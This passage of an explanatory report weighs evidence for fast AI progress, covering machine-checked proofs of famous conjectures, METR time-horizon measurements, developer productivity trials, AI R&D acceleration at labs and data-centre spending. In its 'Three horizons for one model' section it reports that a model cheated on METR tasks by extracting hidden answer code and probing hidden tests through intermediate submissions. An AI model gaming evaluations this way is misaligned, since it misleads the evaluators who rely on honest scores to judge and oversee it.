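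The kernel itself could have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files of Alpöge's proof and then ran separate checkers. Nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three. Lean4lean stopped on five files when it reached its step limit, and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

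On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, endorsed by the nonprofit that develops Lean (the Lean FRO) and by the Mathlib Initiative. Mint (2026) quotes the communities as having "full confidence" in the proof. They certified that the theorem's statement and its proof were correct. Two of the checkers they used, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers read an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

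A few checks were unfinished at that point. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November Lean's own kernel was still rechecking the complete exported proof, and that every finished check had passed. The proof could now be wrong only if several separately written programs made compatible mistakes, or if a definition that many mathematicians have examined were faulty.

A conventional paper can't get this kind of confirmation in a day. In *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, Datta (2026) reports that the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released his own claimed proof of the hypothesis right after Alpöge's announcement. Masullo said it was incomplete. Other mathematicians will have to read it to find out whether anyone can fill the gaps.

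### Claims that came before their reviews

OpenAI presented the Navier–Stokes result on a press call before publishing the proof, The Next Web reported. The company said Lean had accepted the proof, but outsiders had no files to check. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, working with Alpöge, had just posted results on closely related problems with Lean files that anyone could check. Two days later, the European Mathematical Society called the announcement a milestone in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), but said only that the problem "may" have been resolved.

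By November some mathematicians were treating the Navier-Stokes problem as solved, though the Clay Institute had awarded no prize for it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said "Navier-Stokes fell" in an interview reprinted in Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts. It said that many came with Lean proofs and that the others could contain errors. The manuscripts have to be judged individually, and most will probably wait a long time for a specialist to read them. If a manuscript has a Lean proof, someone still has to check that the statement proved in Lean matches the manuscript's claim. The rest are like any other unreviewed paper, except that no human author can answer questions about them.

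OpenAI announced its disproof of the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October, and said that its model had found the proof on 16 October and that Lean had verified it the next day. This time it had arranged for outside reviewers: Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who first proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted it. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the three warned against treating their participation as certification and asked OpenAI for all the raw data. Williams said they had signed no secrecy agreement and would not be paid, according to SMARTmania.cz's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*.

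A panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped set up objected to the arrangement. The day before the announcement, it advised AI companies not to choose who sees results first, because the companies gain credibility from the reputations of the people they choose. It recommended that they release everything to everyone at the same time, in scientific archives and with Lean proofs. On 1 November, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) wrote on their blog about the consequences of the disproof but still only assumed that the proofs were correct.

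| Claim | Announced | Machine check | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős problems | October 2025 | None | Solutions were already in the literature |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown | 8 September 2026 | Lean, reported by OpenAI | Some mathematicians treat it as solved; no prize |
| 722 manuscripts | 6 October 2026 | Lean for many of them | Each needs its own review |
| Exponential time hypothesis is false | 26 October 2026 | Lean, reported by both companies | Experts were reviewing it in early November |
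| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | Lean and several other checkers, run by outsiders | Certified as correct; prize undecided |

### Already in the literature

Lean would not have caught the mistake about the Erdős problems, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, was among the mathematicians who objected. His site marked a problem as open if he knew of no solution, even if someone had already solved it. GPT-5 did something useful in finding papers that Bloom had missed, but that is evidence of skill at searching, not at mathematics. An email to Bloom before the announcement would probably have prevented the error.

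OpenAI handled its next Erdős claim better. In May 2026 it announced that a model had disproved an 80-year-old belief that the best solutions to one of Erdős's problems look roughly like square grids. It published the disproof with comments from Bloom and other mathematicians who had examined it. The model reached a new result using familiar tools. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that it had not invented "something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought people had made little progress partly because they believed the conjecture and so spent little time looking for a counterexample.

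Hours after OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, Anthropic said that its own model had reached a nearly identical proof on the same day, 16 October. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* quotes Impagliazzo as completely shocked by the coincidence. The two models, trained on much the same papers, may have found an argument that the existing literature had brought within reach. If so, the result is new, but two models finding it is weaker evidence of originality than two people finding it independently.

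### Who did what

People had done much of the work on Navier–Stokes before the agents started. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had built a flow out of infinitely many layers, none of which breaks down by itself, although the combined flow does. The force driving the flow was not smooth, so their result did not meet the prize conditions. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the AI-assisted teams appear to have made the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

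OpenAI also had a hint about where to look. It admits that it started because of rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a prize problem. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's staff or agents might also have benefited from work he and Alpöge had done using OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies this. Lean can't help with this dispute, because a proof contains no record of where its ideas came from.

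For the Riemann hypothesis, the main source is Alpöge himself. He says he steered the work towards a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument uses a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. The new work replaces that technique with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Freedom Bunker credits Claude with the chain, while Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with it and Claude with working out how long it had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but also that his account of some parts, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

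Nobody outside Anthropic can yet say how much of the proof was Claude's idea. The full transcripts would show whether Alpöge's messages contained the decisive steps or whether he mostly encouraged the model and picked among its suggestions. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, so there should be several weeks of exchanges to read.

### Attempts that failed

The number of failures doesn't affect whether a verified theorem is true, but it matters for predicting what the system will do next. A system that solves half the problems it tries and one that solves one in 500 can each produce a famous result, and the two announcements will look the same. The panel that advised OpenAI asked companies to publish how they select problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

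The figures companies have released suggest a great deal of searching. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof, which Bubeck said cost several million dollars. If every agent ran the whole time, that is 880,000 hours, or 440 working years for a person. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. All 650 or so ideas from the first session failed. The second session produced a smaller result about how many zeros satisfy the hypothesis, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. Alpöge announced the full proof three months later, so the earlier failures were not good evidence that the problem was out of reach.

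Failed attempts matter much more when people have to judge correctness by reading. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 5 are correct, and referees miss the error in 1 percent of the wrong ones. They will accept the 5 correct proofs and about 10 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the accepted proofs will be wrong. If a checker never accepts a wrong proof, every proof it accepts is correct, however many the model tried.

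### An enzyme system

Most sciences have no such checker. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. That month, the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

To check whether an enzyme system works as described, other laboratories have to obtain the material and repeat the experiments. A success in one laboratory can come from a contaminated sample or a lucky measurement. If researchers test 100 useless candidates with a method that gives a false positive 5 percent of the time, about five will seem to work. Independent replication can take months, and it would not settle the dispute with the Copenhagen group, because Claude may have learned the important part from the people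 who found it even if the enzymes do everything Anthropic says.

This resembles benchmark contamination. Claude's success is evidence that it can make discoveries if it had not seen the group's findings. Otherwise, it shows that Claude can use a result and perhaps extend it. Dated laboratory notebooks could show what the Copenhagen group knew and when, and Claude's logs could show what it had read. A stricter test would give the same starting data to a copy of the model that has never had access to the group's work and check whether it reaches the same conclusion.

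The enzyme case is also relevant to whether the methods behind the mathematical results will work in other fields. An AI system can submit thousands of attempted proofs to Lean in a day and learn immediately which steps fail. A biologist might get one answer a week from an experiment, and that answer may be ambiguous. Success at proving theorems is therefore most informative about fields where checking is fast and inexpensive, such as parts of programming and chip design.

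### What is still open about the Riemann proof

Mathematicians know the hypothesis is true but do not yet fully understand why. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist at Oxford, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Kontorovich said the computer is far pickier than he is, but that he still has to do the work of understanding. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compared the proof to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, an achievement in helicopter technology, not mountaineering.

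That comparison seems too harsh, because the proof is useful before anyone understands it. Mathematicians have proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and those results are now theorems. But a proof often matters most for the ideas that people can reuse elsewhere, and extracting them will take longer. Datta reports that one team has already compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, less than one two-hundredth of its original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation. News reports also mentioned a 250,000-page human-language version, but Alpöge later apologised for that figure and said it was a joke.

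The generalised Riemann hypothesis is only partly settled. Alpöge's files also prove it for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The separate checkers accepted those theorems too, although IBTimes Australia describes the joint statement as certifying the original hypothesis. Mathematicians expect similar statements, still unproved, to hold for much wider families of functions. Alpöge wrote that he expects one such extension to follow "with more time".

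The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from a "pre-AI era". The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. As of December 2026, no journal had published a complete readable account, so under the current rules Alpöge could not receive the money before December 2028.

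### Musk, LeCun and generality

Elon Musk responded to the proof by saying that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun replied on 22 November that this was a strange kind of superintelligence, since there was still no car that could drive itself anywhere a person could ("level-5" self-driving). He pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Musk's company has billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV (2026) reports the exchange.

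There is a good argument for Musk's view. Generations of excellent mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and by Alpöge's account Claude went beyond him in his own field. Easy shortcuts can explain many feats that machines achieve first, but for 167 years everyone would have had to miss a shortcut to proving the hypothesis. Claude is also much more general than Deep Blue was. The same kind of model writes software and answers legal questions, and over a few months in 2026 it helped produce results on fluids, the limits of computation and prime numbers.

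LeCun's example is weaker than his argument. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, as one reply to him noted, though only in some areas. Another reply was that the teenager had 17 years of training, not 20 hours. But LeCun's comparison holds even if the teenager's whole childhood counts as driving practice, because 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, one ten-thousandth of a billion. People can learn a new physical skill from little experience and without a program to mark every attempt, and a proof in Lean is no evidence that Claude can.

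LeCun has the better case on generality. A machine can prove theorems far better than any person and still fall short of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. Musk may still be right that AI is now superhuman in an important field, and that matters more to mathematicians than the definition of AGI.

The proof should still raise an observer's estimate of the chance that AGI is near. Suppose she puts the chance of AGI within five years at 10 percent and thinks such a proof is three times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. Her estimate rises to 25 percent. If she gave the same weight to the Navier–Stokes result and the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis and treated all three as independent, it would rise to 75 percent. But all three came from similar models, in the same few months, on problems where a computer can check the answer. If AI can become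 very good at such problems without becoming general, all three results would be weak evidence for the same reason, so her estimate should stay much closer to 25 percent.

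## Measuring what AI systems do in real work

Lean can check within minutes whether a proof is correct. Most work has no equivalent checker and takes people hours or weeks, so METR instead tracks AI systems' time horizons, measuring the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on each task, and combines the times from successful attempts into one time for that task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the set METR adopted in January 2026, with about four human attempts at a typical task. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

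An AI system then tries every task, usually six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance that the system succeeds and *t* is the human time. A more capable system has a higher *a*, and *b* is the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the value at which *p* is 80 percent.

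Suppose a system succeeds in 80 percent of attempts at 30-minute tasks and a third of attempts at four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 2 on the long ones. The odds fall by a factor of eight as task length doubles three times, so they halve with each doubling. They are therefore 2 to 1 at one hour and 1 to 1 at two hours. The system's 50 percent horizon is two hours, and its 80 percent horizon is 30 minutes.

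The two figures are further apart for recent systems. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 80 percent horizon is more useful to a manager who wants to hand over work without checking it, though the system will still fail one in five tasks of that length.

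A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the AI system usually finishes them several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the system to a new hire or freelancer, because the people METR times have never seen the project before. Success also varies among tasks of the same length. With a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a program can score every task in the original set automatically, and that developers can train systems most effectively on work of that kind.

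### The trend and its changing speed

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50 percent horizon of about four minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) estimated shorter doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, uses a recent doubling time of about three and a half months, which means the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

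Part of this change came from METR's switch to a new set of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new set and 165 days on the older one. The new set also lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, although the models had not changed. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20 percent.

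These differences greatly change forecasts that extend the trend. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, or 3.7 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. Starting from February 2026, systems would reach a one-month horizon in April 2028 if the horizon doubled every seven months, in May 2027 if it doubled every four, and in January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days.

Some doublings are also harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to METR's public data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was less impressive than it looked. The best systems have since passed that range, so this doesn't explain away their recent gains.

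METR warns that time horizons measured above 16 hours are unreliable on the set of tasks it used until November 2026, the longest of which take a person about a day. To find a system's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system often fails, and the best systems now fail few. Small differences in results then change the estimate a lot. Opus 4.6's odds of success fall by only about a third each time the task length doubles, so if it succeeded in 60 percent of attempts at 12-hour tasks instead of 50 percent, its horizon would be 24 hours instead of 12. With ten tasks of that length, one more success would make that difference. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the model's horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

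On 20 November 2026 METR published results on a set with much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

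METR also added tasks that depend on judgement, and AI systems did badly on them. It asked the systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The trend in time horizons is therefore good evidence of how well AI systems do well-defined software work, but much weaker evidence of how well they choose what to work on.

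### Three horizons for one model

A scoring decision can also create an apparent breakthrough. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests.

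| How METR treats cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

By the usual rule, Sol was about level with Opus 4.6, which was several months old. If cheating counts as success, Sol could do nearly seven weeks of full-time work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, changing one rule would make a difference equal to about a year and a half of progress.

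The usual rule may underrate Sol, because a system that cheats on a task might have been able to do it without cheating. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated removes the only data METR had on several of the longest tasks. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. To interpret a sudden jump in a horizon, an observer needs to know how often the system cheated and how the tester counted those attempts.

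### Programmers who thought they were faster

Time horizons measure what AI systems can do alone. To find out how much AI helps people, METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, each about an hour or two of work, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task, so that the tasks done with AI would not be systematically easier or harder than the others.

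Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Even though the developers had done the work themselves, on code they knew well, they believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The ten took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

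The true benefit was probably larger than the trial measured, because the trial missed the people and tasks that gained most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One developer left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

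Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks and one 20-hour task. AI shortens each two-hour task by 10 percent and cuts the 20-hour task to two hours, so the total falls from 40 hours to 20. If the developer withholds the long task from the trial, the measured saving will be only 10 percent.

METR now thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but has no reliable estimate of how much. So the 19 percent slowdown is out of date, but the developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because better tools don't help people estimate how long the work would have taken without them.

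Researchers' excitement depends partly on impressions of this kind. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

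The employees may also have been thinking mainly of the tasks where AI helps. If those tasks make up half of someone's work and AI makes them 12 times as fast, the whole job takes 1/2 + 1/24 of its former time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast.

### AI that does AI research

Anthropic's index of research automation looks like a more direct measure. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. They may overstate Claude's role, but a constant bias can't explain the whole rise. If the raters had wrongly credited Claude with one task in ten all along, the February figure would have been at least 9 percent. A change in the raters or in the kind of work could still explain some of the rise.

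Leading a task also differs from speeding up research. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, published the same month, found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives a newer, higher estimate. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 people there and examined data on unreleased models. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would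 not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. The September and November findings are therefore compatible, because Anthropic's progress could have roughly doubled in speed without AI alone doubling it.

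Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two. METR concludes in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

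The 1.9 figure may be too high. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that much of the publicly visible acceleration was Anthropic catching up with the leaders, and cites economists who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But it notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

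Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster too.

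OpenAI has published more detail. In September it said it had an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives success rates for agents on its researchers' own tasks. Between March and October the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

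If these two groups stand for tasks of about three and six hours, OpenAI's agents have a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours. That is less than a tenth of the horizon reported for the best models on METR's new tasks, which is a working week. Naam finds a similar gap at 80 percent success. After making his own adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he puts the horizons at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. When he extends METR's trend, he gets a horizon 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

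Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code. Someone who knows the code can be up to ten times faster, so a 30-minute task at OpenAI might count as several hours in METR's set. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave a factor of about three unexplained, which probably comes from vague goals and results that no program can score. Still, the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so AI is also improving quickly at real work.

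*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent evidence on research judgement. The researchers gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and stronger models have appeared since. But the papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have memorised the answers, and the judges knew the subject and worked for neither Anthropic nor OpenAI.

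| Result | Who judged the work | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons up to 2026 | Scoring programs, with reviewers looking for cheating | The data and the analysis, as Nguyen and Fithian did |
| Claude "led" 26 percent of research | Anthropic's own models | Not the underlying work |
| Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast | METR staff with inside access | Scores of released models, but not the redacted evidence |
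| Agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks | OpenAI | Not the tasks or the agents' work |
| Agents' research rejected in two cases | The original authors | Others can repeat the study with new papers |

### More code, and what it is worth

Many impressive figures count activity, such as lines of code or money spent on agents, rather than the output people wanted from it, such as a better model or a program that someone uses. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021 to 2024.

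In a note on which some of his colleagues disagree with him, Thomas Kwa of METR estimates what the eightfold increase is worth. Kwa (2026) uses a standard economic formula:

output = (code)^*β* × (other work)^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on code before they had AI. If *β* was half and the other work stayed the same, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. But AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines with AI. Dividing eight by 1.8 gives about 4.4 times as much useful code, which multiplies output by about 2.1.

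Research also needs computing power, which doesn't grow because programmers are faster. Kwa cites an estimate that the overall pace of progress rises with researchers' output to the power 0.55, so 2.8 times the output makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. By that estimate, an eightfold increase in activity less than doubles the pace of progress, even before subtracting code that is barely useful. One of Kwa's examples of such code from METR is redoing a whole project's statistics for a single check. His central estimate is that coding agents have multiplied the output of Anthropic's researchers by about 2.5.

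Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a larger gap in a 2026 study of software development, which MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity*. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match. Developers may have been writing code that nobody needed, or testing, review and decisions about what to build may have slowed them down.

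The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* observes that more research activity does not by itself establish faster scientific progress. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power. That is more informative than a poll about speed because computing power is scarce, though nobody actually had to give any up.

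### Productivity and jobs

Economic statistics lag even further behind what AI can do. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but found no such effect across the workforce.

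These are late indicators. Suppose national productivity figures would jump within a year of AGI's arrival in only 10 percent of cases, and would jump for other reasons in 5 percent of cases without it. If they stay flat, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, and an observer who thought there was a 10 percent chance that AGI had arrived should lower it only to about 9.5 percent. The weak job losses among young workers don't establish that AGI has arrived either, because systems far short of AGI can replace some junior work.

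Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have no immediate effects. They argue that people, organisations and laws limit how fast it spreads, however capable the models become. A hospital with a system that reads scans better than its doctors still has to test it on its own patients, decide who is liable for mistakes, retrain staff and connect it to old records, and a better model shortens few of these steps.

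AI laboratories face fewer of these obstacles. Their staff already use the newest models, much of their work is software, and they can change how they work without outside customers' consent. A laboratory could therefore speed up a great deal while national statistics hardly move, and then release models that are much better than businesses had planned for. METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with the start of such a speed-up. But by the formula Kwa cites, researchers must produce about 3.5 times as much to double the pace of research on a fixed amount of computing power, and he thinks that would basically require AI to do more than 90 percent of the coding. To go much further, AI would have to take over choosing experiments and interpreting results. It was not yet good enough on METR's judgement tasks or in the two cases that Kirgis and colleagues studied.

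## What insiders do with money, careers and secrets

AI companies keep much of the best evidence private, so outsiders have to judge their claims partly by what insiders do. An act is informative when it would be a bad choice for someone who did not believe the claim. A chief executive loses almost nothing by saying that AGI is three years away, even if he doesn't believe it. But an engineer who stops saving for retirement because she expects AGI to make savings pointless will regret it if she is wrong.

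Suppose 20 percent of engineers who believe AGI is near would stop saving, and 2 percent of other engineers would stop for unrelated reasons. Her decision to stop saving is then 10 times as likely if she believes AGI is near as if she doesn't, which is strong evidence that she is sincere. It is much weaker evidence that AGI is near, because engineers can sincerely believe this and be wrong. If 90 percent of engineers believe AGI is near when it is, and 50 percent believe it when it isn't, about 18 percent of them will stop saving when AGI is near and 11 percent when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.7.

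### Spending on data centres

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the spending on AI infrastructure. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that their capital expenditure was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, with forecasts totaling about $755 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure equals about 2.4 percent of American GDP, compared with about 1.5 percent at the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Some of the money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the better forecasting signals because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game".

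Wachter and Wachter infer what the companies must believe from how much they spend. In their model, a firm's optimal capital is proportional to its productivity. If the companies expect at least to break even on their latest investments, they must expect productivity in the AI sector to rise about 2.7-fold. That rise alone would add a total of about 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030, far more than many economists expect but far less than most people expect of AGI. Other scenarios in the model have up to 58 points of extra growth, but they assume further jumps in productivity, which Wachter and Wachter base on industry forecasts rather than on the spending.

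A company can also invest in an outcome it thinks unlikely. Suppose data centres cost $100 billion and will be worth $1 trillion if AGI arrives and $40 billion if it doesn't. They are worth building if the chance of AGI exceeds about 6 percent. The managers who decide are also spending mostly their shareholders' money.

The five companies' bets are also not independent. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use Amazon's chips. To that extent, anyone who treats Amazon's spending and the laboratories' optimism as separate evidence is counting the same belief twice.

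A bubble would produce the same figures. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models investors who overestimate the return on AI capital and bid up its price, which encourages companies to build more. In the model, AI also moves income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of it, and the extra saving lowers interest rates until the economy can support more capital than before. The overvaluation has to end. If companies have built enough by the time prices fall, the economy keeps the larger stock of capital, but if prices fall too soon, the boom collapses. The boom therefore does not show that investors have judged the technology correctly, and a crash would not show that it had failed, just as the internet went on growing after the dot-com crash.

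Share prices are even harder to interpret. Investors who fear an AI disaster should pay less for shares, while those who expect rapid growth should expect higher profits but may also value future profits less. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written by AI agents apart from its preface, adds that people may buy AI shares as insurance against a future in which AI takes away their other income. They may do so even if they think that future is unlikely.

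### Interest rates

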